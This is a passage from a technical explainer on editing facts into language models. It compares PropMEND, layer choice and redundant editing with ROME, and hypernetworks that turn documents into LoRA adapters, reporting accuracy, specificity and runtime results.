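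Memorized pairs can't explain the results for new entities. The editor's training included no questions about Portugal, so an answer such as "Lisbon" has to come from the model's existing knowledge. Some answers, such as the euro, recur across entities, so a common guess will sometimes be right, but 34.7% is about five times the unedited model's score. The editor seems to have learned to connect a new fact to knowledge already in the model, but mostly for relations included in its training. It showed little of this ability when both the entities and the relations were new.

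PropMEND's accuracy depends heavily on the practice questions used in training. Using a smaller variant that edits only five layers, Liu and colleagues replaced the consequence questions in the outer loss with paraphrases, changing nothing else. Accuracy on familiar questions fell from 56.7% to 10.6%, barely above the unedited model's 8.0%. Computing the inner loss on the answers alone, as MEND does, lowered accuracy on familiar questions from 56.7% to 42.5% but made almost no difference for new entities (30.0% against 30.6%).

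The pattern also holds for Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 76.7% on familiar questions and 18.3% when both parts were new. In that last case, specificity fell from 90.7% to 77.5%.

PropMEND's success with the Melbourne edit would therefore depend on whether its training had included questions about rivers and cities. The edit is also harder than the stories in one respect, because the model has already learned a different capital for Australia but has no earlier birthplace for Adam Jacobson.

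### Why the choice of layers matters

Shi's work on bridge questions showed that a model needs to identify Melbourne early enough for later layers to look up the river. If an edit introduces Melbourne only near the top of the network, the layers that could have supplied the river have already run. Researchers call this "hopping too late".

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tested this by making ROME edits at different depths in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The edited fact is the first hop in the river question and the second in "What is the capital of the country where Sydney lies?", where the model has to get from Sydney to Australia before it can use the edit. Each cell in the middle columns gives accuracy on a rephrasing of the edited fact, then on the two-hop question. The last column gives specificity on 100 CounterFact edits.

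| Layers edited | Edit in the first hop | Edit in the second hop | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% / 28.3% | 79.7% / 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 89.6% / 22.5% | 72.1% / 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 72.5% / 14.2% | 52.6% / 8.9% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 31.7% / 3.3% | 28.1% / 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% / 23.3% | 91.6% / 39.8% | 17.0% |

The best depth for an edit depends on the kind of question a user will ask, which nobody can know in advance. An early edit suits the river question because it leaves many layers for the second step, but it suits the Sydney question badly because the model may not have identified the country as Australia by layer 5.

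Edits at later layers also generalize less well to new wordings. In the study, the average cosine similarity between the keys ROME computes from original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. In later layers, the state at "Australia" depends more on the surrounding words, so a reworded question is less likely to match the stored key.

The study's remedy, redundant editing, writes the same fact into several layers. With six copies, average two-hop accuracy rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, which the paper presents as better multi-hop reasoning. The whole gain came from second-hop edits, while accuracy on first-hop edits fell by five points. In a second-hop question, the correct answer is the edit's own target, so a model that outputs "Melbourne" too readily will get the Sydney question right. The drop in specificity suggests this happened often. The free text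 also became much more repetitive.

A further check on the first-hop edits supports the same conclusion. The researchers looked at questions that the model would have answered correctly if the edit's target had not been available as an answer. The target displaced the correct answer in 30% of these cases with one edit at layer 5, and in 56% with six copies.

These results help explain why PropMEND edits lower layers than MEND. All the multi-hop questions about Adam Jacobson use the new fact in the first hop, where late edits work worst. When Liu and colleagues moved the five-layer variant from layers 18–22 of Qwen's 28 to the top five, accuracy on familiar questions fell from 56.7% to 41.2%. When they edited roughly the upper half of the network, accuracy reached 64.0%, although this also gave the editor more weights to change.

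PropMEND changes many layers without the collapse in specificity that redundant editing caused. One likely reason is that redundant editing computes each layer's change as if it were the only one, then adds them all. PropMEND's outer loss scores the combined effect of all the changes, including their effect on unrelated inputs.

### Runtime, memory and limits

In a test of 50 edits to Qwen2.5-1.5B, PropMEND added about two seconds per edit, compared with 21 for MEMIT and 29 for full fine-tuning. It needed about 10 gigabytes of extra memory, while MEMIT needed 5 and fine-tuning 25. Putting the fact in the prompt added almost no time or memory. These times exclude training the editor. The number of layers edited affects PropMEND's time and memory use more than the hypernetwork does.

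Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, and PropMEND may well share MEND's problems with combined and sequential edits. To address this, they suggest including several gradient updates in the inner loop during training. They also scored only short answers. In preliminary tests, edited models tended to write worse text when a question called for a longer reply, which would matter for a task like the diplomat's trip.

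They list the editor's size as another limit and say it is as large as the edited model. The standard editor is about a tenth the size of the edited model, but the one that reached 98.5% is more than twice its size. All the models tested had between one and three billion weights.

### From documents to adapters

PropMEND accepts any text as an edit, but its training stories follow a small set of templates. Hypernetworks that turn documents into LoRA adapters train on far more varied text. *Doc-to-LoRA*, from Sakana AI, used about 3.2 million passages, most of them from the web, with ten generated questions for each web passage.

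The hypernetwork H doesn't start from a gradient. The unmodified model reads a document c, and H receives the model's internal states at every layer. A fixed number of learned query vectors collect information from these states, and each one becomes a row of the LoRA matrix A and a column of B. For each question x, training then minimizes

KL( p_θ(· | x, c) ‖ p_θ₊H₍c₎(· | x) ).

This is context distillation again, with the document in the teacher's prompt (left) and the generated adapter in the student (right).

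The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine information from several Wikipedia articles. Scores are relative to the same model's score with the articles in its prompt, truncated when they were too long to fit.

| Method | Relative score | Time per set of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90% | 40 s |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86% | 0.2 s |
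| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 s |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70% | 73 s |

The first row is an upper bound, because nobody knows a user's question in advance. The model scored only 0.34 out of 1 with the articles in its prompt, so 86% of that score is still a weak result. On two other sets of long documents, Doc-to-LoRA reached only about half of the prompted score.

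Its broad training seems to help with unfamiliar kinds of question. When the researchers removed the question-answering datasets from training and kept only the web passages, the relative score on SQuAD rose from 81% to 84%, but on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, it fell from 66% to 57%. However, the articles in these tests contain most of the information needed, whereas the river question requires the model to combine the document with knowledge found only in its original weights. The tests also don't show whether an adapter can override a fact as familiar as Canberra being the capital of Australia.

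Specificity is poor, as the adapters lower scores on unrelated questions. The researchers generated an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked SQuAD questions without their passages. The model scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in its prompt. An adapter made from an unrelated book chapter also lowered the score, from 0.175 to 0.126. Every training question concerned the document that produced the adapter, so training did not penalize the hypernetwork for changing other answers. The researchers suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data.

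Later systems change how the hypernetwork produces the weights. Doc-to-LoRA generates each layer's matrices independently, while the method in *Encode Once, Answer Many* generates them all together. That could matter for two-hop questions, where one layer must use what an earlier layer retrieved. *Internalizer* shares most of its weights across different base models and adds only thin input and output layers for each, so moving it to a new model takes little compute.

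Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document into chunks and joins their adapters, so the combined adapter grows with the length of the text. The method in *Latent Merger* instead produces one fixed-size adapter for a whole set of documents.

According to *vSFT* (2026), other researchers have extended these hypernetworks to code repositories and to skills for AI agents. *vSFT* itself uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's written feedback. Because the hypernetwork generates the adapter from text, people can store and revise the text and generate the weights only when they need them. If the news story about the move to Melbourne contained a mistake, someone could correct the story and generate a new adapter without having to undo a change to the original weights.
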